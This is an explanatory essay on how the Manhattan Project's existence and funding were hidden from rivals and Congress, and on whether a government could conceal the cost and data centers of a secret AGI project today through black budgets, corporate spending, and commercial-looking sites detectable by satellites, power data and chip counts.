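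The withholding came too late to hide the basic idea. In February 1941 another Soviet physicist wrote that recent papers, most of them foreign, pointed to a chain reaction in uranium-235, and he wanted the military to organize work on it (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). His letter fits the argument of Wellerstein's later book on nuclear secrecy that knowledge is very hard to keep secret once it exists, as described in a review by Harris (2021), *How nuclear information has been hidden*. The American editors could still protect everything that physicists discovered after they stopped publishing.

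Flerov wrote a series of letters to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942. In the simpler, popular version of the story, he noticed the silence and wrote to Stalin, who then started the Soviet bomb program. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* gives only the year, 1942, for the letter to Stalin. *АТОМНАЯ ЭРА* ("Atomic Era"), a Russian history that draws on the Academy of Sciences' archives, puts his appeals to Stalin, Stalin's secretary and the government's science commissioner, Sergei Kaftanov, in the spring and summer of that year.

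In the Nuclear Museum's translation of his letter, Flerov asked for a meeting on nuclear research. He warned that if the West succeeded first, the consequences would be so large that nobody in Moscow would stop to work out who was to blame for letting the Soviet research lapse. Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter. Quotations from Flerov's letters need some caution. The encyclopedia biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* lists a 2000 article by German Goncharov entirely about distorted versions of them in print.

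The order of events also weakens the popular version a little. According to Scientific Russia, Flerov read the journals in the university library at Voronezh, where his air regiment went after he finished training. But he had already given a talk on the military use of atomic energy in December 1941, while he was still a trainee. If that order is right, the missing papers confirmed something he already believed. Their absence would still have been useful to him, because an official who couldn't follow the physics could understand that the Americans had stopped publishing.

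Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, noticed the same gap but was much less alarmed. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether anyone could really use atomic energy. Khlopin replied that military use during the war was very unlikely. He added that foreign publications had almost stopped over the past year, but that he had no other reason to think other countries took the work seriously and were doing it in secret.

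Both men correctly inferred from the clue that somebody abroad thought the subject was worth hiding. They couldn't tell from it where the work was, what it cost, which method the Americans had picked or whether any of it was succeeding. The journals would have looked the same if the secret work had been a small project that was making no progress.

A halt in publishing was easy to misread, and the clue that rightly alarmed Flerov about the United States also led him to greatly exaggerate the danger from Germany. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that physicists in Germany had stopped publishing too, and argued that the Germans must also be working on a bomb. Germany did have a uranium project, but it was nowhere near producing a weapon.

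Wellerstein writes that a few others besides the Soviets worked out part of the secret, including a group of Indian physicists who had no spies but noticed the clues.

### What the spies added

Through espionage, the Soviets got information that they could not get from journals. Reports on British uranium research reached Moscow in autumn 1941. In August 1942, military intelligence sent Kaftanov material on foreign work. He later recalled that this material and a letter from Flerov together persuaded him to act. He and the physicist Abram Ioffe signed a short appeal to the State Defense Committee.

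Stalin approved the resulting decree on September 28, 1942, the same month Groves took over the Manhattan Project, when the Americans were about to start building factories. That decree, the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), ordered the Academy to restart its research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

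Igor Kurchatov, Flerov's former supervisor, became head of the new laboratory in March 1943. Later that month, while Hanford was still mostly a construction camp, he learned from intelligence reports that plutonium offered a second route to a bomb, and he added it to the program. In 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People’s Commissar for State Security)* confirmed that important data on the start of the American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, a study of secret police documents, argues that Soviet agents gathered precise information on how the Americans enriched uranium.

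The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. In 1941 he began passing information on British work. Britain sent him to New York in late 1943 to work on the theory behind the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, and he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In February and June 1945 he gave a courier detailed accounts of the plutonium bomb. The June account covered its design and dimensions, and he said a test was coming in July.

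The day after Fuchs's delivery in June 1945, David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, gave sketches of the molds for the bomb's explosive charges to the same courier. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, had independently offered the Soviets information on the plutonium bomb in the autumn of 1944.

Compartmentalization worked much better against Greenglass than against Fuchs. Greenglass knew the parts that came through his workshop and picked up the rest from talk, so his sketches were crude. Fuchs worked on the theory of the whole weapon, which nobody could have done knowing only one component. He had also joined the project through an official exchange with an ally, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk.

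### How much did the espionage help?

The first Soviet bomb used the basic design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested it on August 29, 1949, about four years and six weeks after the first American test. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two, though some think it saved much less.

The argument for a large saving is that the spies told Kurchatov which routes to a bomb worked. The Americans had paid for several at once because they didn't know which would work, and they had to redesign their plutonium weapon in 1944 when the first design failed. Kurchatov could skip much of that work.

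It seems quite possible that Fuchs's information saved the Soviets a year or less, because design was never the slowest part of their program. They were short of uranium ore in the early years and had to build an entire industry to process it. Most of the American money had gone into factories, which stolen information could not replace. The Soviets also spent time checking stolen results because they feared that the Americans might have planted false ones. Still, nobody can know how long the program would have taken without Fuchs.

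For almost three years, the Soviet leadership did surprisingly little with the information it had. On September 29, 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, about the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad, in a letter that the Wilson Center has published in translation. He complained that the Soviet effort was "completely unsatisfactory". The country was fighting for survival and had little to spare, which explains much of the inaction.

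Stalin set up a powerful committee to run a full-scale atomic bomb program only on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. His spies had already told him the American project's purpose, much of its method and the approximate date of the test. The bombing proved that the bomb worked, and this seems to have influenced him more than the reports had. A rival may therefore know about a secret project without acting on it, and from Washington in 1944 such a rival would have looked much the same as one that knew nothing.

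### Why Germany and Japan missed it

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts are unusually good evidence of what German physicists knew. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, laughed off a colleague's suggestion that there might be hidden microphones, so the men probably weren't performing for the British.

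On the evening of August 6, they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg said he didn't believe a word of it and wondered whether the Americans were calling some ordinary explosive an atomic bomb. Several of the others suspected a bluff. They clearly had not known that a bomb was close.

That same evening, Heisenberg was still saying a bomb would need something like a ton of uranium-235, when the Hiroshima bomb had used some tens of kilograms. About a week later, without any new documents, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with a much better calculation. He had learned mainly that a bomb was possible, which gave him a reason to redo his sums.

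The Germans' mistake dated back to 1942, when the German army concluded that atomic weapons would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the uranium research. Heisenberg knew in general terms that the Allies might be interested in atomic energy, and he had discussed the subject with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941. But if German experts thought they couldn't build a bomb during the war, they had little reason to suspect that the Americans were about to, so German officials had little reason to send agents to look for big new factories in Tennessee.

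Japanese physicists made a similar error. A naval committee concluded in 1943 that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but that even the United States would probably not build one during the war. The Japanese army ran a small uranium project under the physicist Yoshio Nishina. After Hiroshima, the government had to send Nishina to the ruins to confirm that the bomb was atomic. Some Japanese scientists may have had suspicions about the American work, but they don't seem to have given a warning that anyone acted on.

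Wellerstein stresses how lucky the Americans were. An enemy could have pieced together a great many available clues, including Raper's article. If the Axis governments noticed the article, they don't seem to have done much with it. In Wellerstein's view, Groves wanted total control over information but got only enough to keep the project mostly hidden "with a bit of luck".

American secrecy was much the same toward Germany and the Soviet Union, but it failed against the Soviets. They had sympathizers who volunteered to spy from inside the project, which Germany did not, and at least a few Soviet scientists asked the right question early. Most of the credit for German ignorance should therefore go to the Germans' own misjudgment, which the Army couldn't have arranged and didn't know about until late in the war.

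Secrecy still mattered because it left Germany's misjudgment uncorrected. Discovering the project could have mattered a great deal in 1942. If the German army had learned then that American experts thought a bomb was achievable within a few years, it might have decided differently about its own program. That confidence was the fact most worth hiding from Germany, and a short message could have revealed it. By 1944 a German discovery might not have mattered much, since Germany had no practical way to bomb Oak Ridge and very little time to build its own bomb.

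By July 1945, the main audiences knew very different amounts:

| Audience | Existence | Purpose | Progress | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People living near the sites | Yes | Mostly wrong guesses | No | No |
| Most project workers | Yes | No | No | Their own task |
| Washington insiders | Yes | Roughly | Little | No |
| Soviet leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the coming test | Much of it, including the plutonium bomb's design |
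| German physicists | Vague suspicions | Thought a wartime bomb out of reach | No | Basic physics only |
| Japanese physicists | Some suspicions | Thought a wartime bomb unlikely | No | Basic physics only |

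## How was the money hidden from Congress, and could it be hidden now?

Congress had more reason than the neighbors of Oak Ridge to look into the Manhattan Project, because it was paying for it. Under the Constitution, the government can spend public money only after Congress passes a law setting it aside, called an appropriation. Groves nevertheless applied compartmentalization to members of Congress as well as machine operators, and he didn't think holding office entitled anyone to information. By early 1945 most members still didn't know what the project was for, but many knew it was huge, and a few were angry about it.

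### From borrowed accounts to a line in a bill

On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, to find out what a bomb would cost. He indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Finding it became much simpler two months later, when the United States entered the war.

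At first the Army paid for the project with money it already had. Most came from the budget category for its engineers, whose usual work was construction, so large payments for land and concrete looked normal. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, describes this as siphoning money technically meant for other things, though she doesn't know exactly how officials did it.

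This method couldn't cover the cost of the factories. The project's leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July 1944, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Statecraft puts the amount Congress authorized that year at $800 million. To get that much new money past the appropriations committees, the Army needed help from members of Congress, and Roosevelt approved briefings for the leaders of both parties.

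On February 18, 1944, Bush went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, with Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. The House majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, joined them. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described how the bomb fit into the plan for winning the war. The three congressmen promised to handle the money in committee so that its purpose wouldn't come out.

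Four senators heard much the same in June: the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. One got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting.

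The two briefings account for seven legislators. Statecraft's introduction gives the number as eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. Seven is better supported, since the National Counterintelligence Center's history names all seven and neither source names an eighth. Rayburn and the others may have had to tell someone else in order to keep their promise. At least one reporter also seems to have found out. Rayburn told a historian that he once saw a briefed congressman talking to a journalist and looking guilty. He took the journalist aside and said a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't.

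The money went into the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The report on the hearings explained the item in vague language about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who asked about it, though one senator objected to a different provision that he thought had little to do with the military. She admits she wouldn't have noticed the phrase either.

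### Truman and the plant at Pasco

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. In 1943 it came across Hanford, a very expensive plant near Pasco, Washington. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17 and said the plant was part of an important secret development. According to *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), Truman cut him off before he could explain, saying "that's all I need to know".

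Even after the call, a *Washington Post* columnist announced late that year that Truman's committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper ran the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up before the Office of Censorship got it withdrawn. At some point the committee decided to visit the plant, and the War Department refused.

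Truman was the senator best placed to find out what the government was buying, but he had agreed not to ask. He still didn't learn what Hanford was for when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson first told him about the bomb only after Roosevelt's death in April made him president, and Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing later that month.

### Patterson's memo

The best record of what Congress had noticed comes from Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, who had to keep asking it for money. He described his difficulties to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 25, 1945). He wrote that the project's funds had come from the Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production" money he supervised, and that he and Marshall had testified about the project in closed sessions, off the record.

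Two weeks earlier, the "Expediting Production" account had run short, and Patterson had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He told the members that the project was extremely secret, ordered by the president and very important to winning the war. When they asked what it had cost so far, he said $1.2 billion, which was more than half of its eventual cost. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

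Members who had not been briefed were less patient. Patterson wrote that the project employed 120,000 people and that the Army had struggled to recruit them. Constituents told their representatives about the project and passed on rumors of great waste and expensive housing. He reported "a growing restlessness and impatience among Members of Congress" over the project's size, its cost and the lack of any official explanation.

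### Engel's trip to Oak Ridge

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was the most persistent of them. He toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army wouldn't let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit around the start of 1944, but Engel raised the subject again a year later, when he had more funding to vote on.

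Patterson and Groves met Engel on February 24, 1945, in the office of John Taber, another Republican on the committee. Engel had written to Stimson about the project, and Patterson told him it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. Patterson also told the congressmen that he didn't know the nature of the project. True or not, this was convenient, because they couldn't press him for details.

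Engel replied that his job was to find out what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Much of the argument was about land, roads and housing. Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, a friendlier colleague, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel for a while. The department could use the figures to answer a question about waste without revealing anything about uranium. Patterson needed a decision by Tuesday night because the House was due to debate the spending on Wednesday.

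Stimson took seriously Engel's threat to give a floor speech about waste unless he could see Oak Ridge. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves remembers spending most of an afternoon with Stimson writing a letter about Engel. When one of Stimson's closest aides suggested different wording, Stimson lost his temper and threw him out of the office. Groves places the threatened speech in the Senate, but Engel sat in the House, so Groves's memory of the details may be unreliable.

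Stimson and Taber eventually persuaded Engel not to object on the floor, in return for a promise that he could visit some of the project's outlying installations. The War Department expected other members to ask questions soon too. On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen", as quoted by the National Counterintelligence Center.

Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the congressional visit, but Truman approved it. In May, Groves guided Engel, Taber and three other members of the Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge for two days. They were then willing to support the next year's budget. Groves later claimed they had even asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson treats this story with some suspicion.

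Members of Congress could learn how large the project was from their constituents, who saw farmers lose their land and contractors hire carpenters in large numbers. The constituents didn't know the project's purpose, so they couldn't pass it on. Members who knew only the size naturally suspected waste, and the Army couldn't fully answer the charge without explaining what the money was for.

The arrangement lasted because most members trusted their leaders in wartime, but it might not have lasted much longer. The visit to Oak Ridge came barely three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. If the bomb had taken another two years, Groves would probably have had to give members many more tours.

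### What the same share would cost now

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) start from the same 0.4 percent of GDP as Chessen and Martell, but equate it to about $122 billion a year now. They put peak NASA spending during Apollo at twice that share, about $244 billion. Their benchmark is what the country was once willing to spend, and AGI could cost more or less. They leave open how secret such a project would be.

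The natural place to hide money for a secret AGI project is the black budget, government spending whose purpose is withheld from the public and from most legislators. Edmondson cites a theory from the journalist Tim Weiner's book *Blank Check* that the 1944 "expediting production" item was the first example. The government now publishes a total for intelligence spending each year, but little about how it spends the money. The total for fiscal 2024 was $106.3 billion, made up of $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA among other agencies, and $29.8 billion for the Military Intelligence Program.

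An AGI project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would therefore cost about 1.15 times as much as all American intelligence work in that year. Fitting the project inside the intelligence budget would roughly double both the budget and its published total. The president can withhold the figure for the national program, but only by giving the intelligence committees an unclassified statement that publishing it would damage national security. Analysts who had seen a figure every year since 2007 would notice its absence, much as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers.

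The military budget as a whole could hide more money, but an AGI project would be harder to hide there than the bomb was in 1944. The United States spent about $83 billion on defense in fiscal 1945, so the $800 million for the bomb was about 1 percent of it. It now spends between $900 billion and $1 trillion a year, and $122 billion would be about an eighth of that. The other services would probably notice a claim that large, and they have allies in Congress.

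A government could hide a smaller project much more easily. One costing $10 billion a year would take about 1 percent of today's defense budget, the same share the bomb took in 1944.

### Who would have to be told

Congress now has regular procedures for secret spending, whereas Rayburn had to improvise. A classified annex to a spending bill explains what the vague lines in the public text pay for. The defense appropriations subcommittees see the details, and the intelligence committees have to authorize intelligence spending separately. Other members can generally ask to read the annex in a secure room, but they would be unlikely to ask without some reason.

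The best-known restricted briefing goes to the "Gang of Eight", the four party leaders in the two chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert action to those eight. But the law defines a covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role, so it isn't clear that an AI laboratory in the United States would qualify.

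A closer fit would be a special access program, the Pentagon's name for a project with tighter controls than ordinary classified work. The Pentagon normally has to notify the defense committees 30 days before starting one, and then report on it every year. If the secretary of defense decides that reporting the details would harm national security, he can leave them out and tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. So today the Pentagon could legally tell as few as perhaps a dozen members of Congress, only slightly more than knew about the Manhattan Project in 1944.

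It is harder to judge whether they would keep quiet. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that the secret couldn't be kept now because some member would leak it for attention. She is less sure, because the members who reach the senior posts on these committees tend to be discreet. In her experience, legislators talk when they think officials are holding something back. In 2020, Senator Mike Lee came out of a briefing on the strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and said on television that the answers had been unsatisfactory, as Engel probably would have done.

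### Companies' own books

The government could also avoid asking Congress for the money by letting private companies spend their own. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), almost six times Berg and Ho's benchmark for a Manhattan-sized project. Fortune reported in July that Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, but a Manhattan-sized project could easily fit within them.

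Congress appropriates only public money. If a company such as Amazon agreed to build AGI under government direction with its own money, the project would need no appropriation, and no official in Patterson's position would have to explain the spending in a closed session. Of the routes described here, this looks like the easiest way to keep the cost from legislators, but it depends on willing companies. If the government seized the computing capacity or paid for it, the project would involve public money.

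The companies would still have to report to their shareholders. The Manhattan Project's security officers worried about such disclosures too, and they checked the stock registration statements that contractors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. Listed companies today must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. These accounts show total capital spending. Companies must also describe their main businesses and any risks that matter to investors, and they may not mislead investors about anything important.

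These rules require companies to disclose much more about the size of their spending than about its purpose. A company doesn't normally have to say what each data center cost or which model it trained there. Alphabet, for example, reports its servers and data centers under "technical infrastructure". Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Amazon's sales passed $600 billion in 2024, so a secret government contract there could reach $60 billion a year before it triggered that rule.

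Investors would be harder to satisfy than the rules. If a company spent $50 billion on a project that earned nothing, shareholders would eventually ask where the money went, as Engel did. But a company already known for AI research could truthfully say that it was spending heavily on AI research.

The law also has an exemption for national security. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) lifts those duties for people who cooperate with a federal agency on a national security matter, if the head of the agency gives them a specific written directive under the president's authority. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to authorize such directives.

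The exemption covers only records and controls, and its text doesn't suspend the separate duty to file annual and quarterly reports or the laws against fraud. Another SEC rule forbids companies to put classified information in their filings. They must replace it with an agency's statement that the material is classified, so an attentive reader would know that something was missing.

A directive under section 13(b)(3) also expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Each October 1, the agency head must send the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force during the past year. A president could use the exemption to keep a project out of a company's ordinary books, but if the agency followed the law, it would tell some members of Congress that he had done so.

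## If an AI site is in plain view, can its purpose be hidden?

A government that hid the cost of an AGI project would still have to house the chips. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model fills several very large buildings. Outsiders would see the buildings, just as people in East Tennessee saw Oak Ridge, and the government would have to hope they misjudged what the buildings were for.

A state would struggle to pass off an AI data center as something else, such as an aluminum smelter, but it would have a much better chance of hiding who uses the chips and what for. In 1943 nobody had seen a uranium enrichment plant, so outsiders could have taken Oak Ridge for almost anything. AI data centers are already familiar, and anyone can look up the largest ones by name online.

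### What outsiders can see

Much of the public information about these sites comes from a database kept by Epoch AI, which also published Berg and Ho's cost estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's cost, computing capacity and IT power, which is the electricity used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

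Cooling equipment is one of the most useful things in the pictures. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which machinery on the roof or beside the building has to remove. An analyst can use the amount of cooling to estimate how much power a building uses, and from that roughly how many chips it holds. TechSpot reports that the researchers also used land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. They estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion to build.

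Each step in such an estimate adds some error. Epoch AI publishes its corrections in a log, *AI data centers updates*. On November 6, 2026, it lowered its estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI also lowered its power estimate from 184 to 170 megawatts and added a second type of Huawei chip to the site's listing. An error of 9 percent in computing capacity is small for a foreign company's site, and far too small to hide a major project.

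An ordinary satellite image shows that a building exists, but a thermal image can also show whether it is running. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page from the satellite company SatVu, claims that thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters reveal when cooling systems start up and which buildings on a campus are drawing power. If this is true, a government couldn't pretend for long that a finished site was still empty. But thermal images would not show what the chips were computing.

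Permits usually name an applicant and describe equipment, so they help establish who owns a site and how big it is. Utility records show how much electricity a customer uses and when. A foreign government can't normally read these records without the utility's help or a spy, but it can buy satellite images. Epoch AI buys such images, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses them, in an industry model that it sells to companies.

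None of these records gives direct evidence of a site's purpose. Epoch AI says only that companies may use the data centers in its database to experiment on, train or deploy models. The owner may also not be the user. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but its competitor Anthropic as the user. The public knows this because the companies disclosed the arrangement, which no picture of the building could have revealed.

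People are the best source of evidence about a site's purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six main kinds of evidence for checking whether countries are obeying a future treaty, and three come from people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They class satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. But they can't say how well human sources would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

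An intelligence agency would combine these sources. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government might organize such a project, suggests monitoring China's AI work through data on electricity use, chip smuggling and lists of the most important researchers. China could presumably monitor an American project in much the same way. American permits and company reports would be easier to get, because they are often public, but utility records would be harder.

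### How small must a site be to escape notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size outsiders stop being able to find a data center. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and are mainly interested in enforcing a treaty on AI. Their answer applies equally well to a secret national project. For sites whose owners haven't tried to conceal them, the estimates look roughly like this:

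| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outside | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or hotel | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary commercial air-conditioning units | Rarely, from physical signs |

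The cutoff is near 10 megawatts because of cooling. A data center of that size can fit into about 2,000 square meters, which isn't large for a commercial building, but it still needs heavy cooling machinery. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers beside it therefore looks odd from above.

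The evidence for this cutoff is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It rests mainly on one researcher's test of a satellite-image classifier, which recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public images.

Electricity use is a weaker clue than cooling. A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals can do that too. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using up to 500 megawatts.

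A state AGI project would be far above the cutoff. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is less than one percent of the capacity of the largest sites operating in late 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't completely rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Counting the chips

Another approach is to count chips rather than look for buildings. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of them, and only three companies make the special memory they need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips through this narrow supply chain is more reliable than trying to spot secret data centers. They also expect that several data centers will increasingly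 be able to work together on one training run, in which case no single building would reveal the project's size.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies or unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

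That is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If the missing chips were about as powerful as H100s, a million of them would nearly match Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data center in Tennessee. The real limit is probably much lower, because one owner is unlikely to have gathered almost all of the missing chips. Some must belong to small firms that never appeared in the records.

The bound is less useful against a project like the one Aschenbrenner describes, in which the government works through existing companies. Such a project could use some of the 15.7 million chips that already have known owners, so it wouldn't need any missing chips and the count would stay the same.

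Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The sites that Epoch AI had identified by then held only 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, or about 3 million. So more than 12 million chips had a publicly known owner but no publicly known location. That gap has probably shrunk, because Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that it was expanding its data center research.

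### The power comparison

Reed calculates that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of the country's electricity in August 1945. Today's AI sites use much more electricity than Oak Ridge did, but the country also generates much more.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts of IT power, more than the average demand of San Diego. By November it had lost first place in that ranking to Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had reached about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 still led in computing capacity.

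The United States generated roughly 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, the latest full year, which is an average of about 502 gigawatts. Berg and Ho estimate that a much larger project, using the roughly 27 million H100-equivalents the country could assemble by pooling its chips at the end of 2027, would need 7.4 gigawatts.

| Site | Power in megawatts | Share of average US generation |
|---|---|---|
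| Oak Ridge, August 1945 | 269 | 0.9% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 | 0.19% |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 7,400 | 1.5% |

Colossus 2 can draw three and a half times as much power as Oak Ridge did, but its share of national generation is only about a fifth of Oak Ridge's. The national project's share would be about 1.6 times Oak Ridge's. An error of a few percent in the 2025 total would barely change these results. The figure for Colossus 2 is also approximate because it leaves out cooling, which makes it too low, and assumes that the site always runs at full power, which makes it too high.

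The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts may well be too low. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and that the project uses 40 percent of their capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, which allows a rough check. If Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million, so each H100-equivalent there uses about 820 watts. At that rate, 27 million of them would need about 22 gigawatts, or 4.4 percent of national generation. Newer chips should lower this figure, but perhaps not to 7.4 gigawatts.

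At these shares, national electricity statistics wouldn't expose a project the size of Colossus 2. Growing demand from data centers could hide even a secret project with a 1.5 percent share, much as the growth of war industry hid Oak Ridge.

The shares don't measure how conspicuous a site would be to its neighbors. If the whole national project were in one place, it would use more electricity than New York City, which averages 5.7 gigawatts. It would take nearly 5 percent of generating capacity in Texas, which Berg and Ho assume to be 155 gigawatts, and about 15 percent in Pennsylvania, which has 48 gigawatts. The lines into Oak Ridge could carry about an eighth of TVA's capacity, so a project in Pennsylvania would be about as conspicuous in its region as Oak Ridge was, and one in Texas would be considerably less so.

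They also don't show how people would interpret the power use. An analyst who noticed a huge new load in Tennessee in 1945 would have thought of aluminum, but one who notices a new one-gigawatt load now will probably think of AI first, and will be right. That analyst could still miss a secret project by assuming that the AI is commercial.

### Hundreds of similar buildings

That assumption would usually be correct. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced data center campuses above 100 megawatts since early 2021. Companies won't build all of them, but even a fraction would make a state site one of many large data centers.

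Many features that might look suspicious are normal for commercial sites. AI companies have good reasons to put fences and guards around buildings full of expensive chips and to keep quiet about the models they are training. A government that ran its project in such a building might not need a false story. Its staff could truthfully say they worked at an AI data center and let listeners assume it was a commercial one.

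The cover works better where there are many similar sites. North America accounts for 80 percent of the planned power in the proposals Uptime Intelligence identified in 2025, so an American project would have the most similar sites around it. A project of the same size in a country with only a few large data centers would attract more suspicion, because analysts could examine each one.

It also works better for a medium-sized site than for a giant one. Plenty of campuses will use a few hundred megawatts, but only one tracked by Epoch AI had passed 1,000 by November 2026. A single site using 7,400 would be seven times the size of that one, and analysts would want to know who was paying for it. So for now, the government probably couldn't build a Manhattan-sized project in one place and make it look ordinary.

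Commercial growth may remove that problem. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would grow from Colossus 2's roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents to 27 million in a little under three years. By then, a government site of that size might not stand out from the newest commercial ones. The trend could easily slow before then, since power plants take years to build.

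### Does the state need a site of its own?

Some people doubt that a government would need to take over AI data centers. Governments don't own most of the industry behind their weapons. They buy steel, electricity and computers on the open market, and keep only the designs and the final assembly secret. The state controls an unusually large share of the production process for nuclear weapons, so the Manhattan Project may be a misleading guide to other technologies.

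By the same argument, a government could let companies train general-purpose AI models in the open and make only the last changes in secret. It could give a commercial model classified data, connect it to military systems and train a small staff to use it. These steps would need far less compute than training the model. There would be no secret factory to find, because the large data centers really would be commercial.

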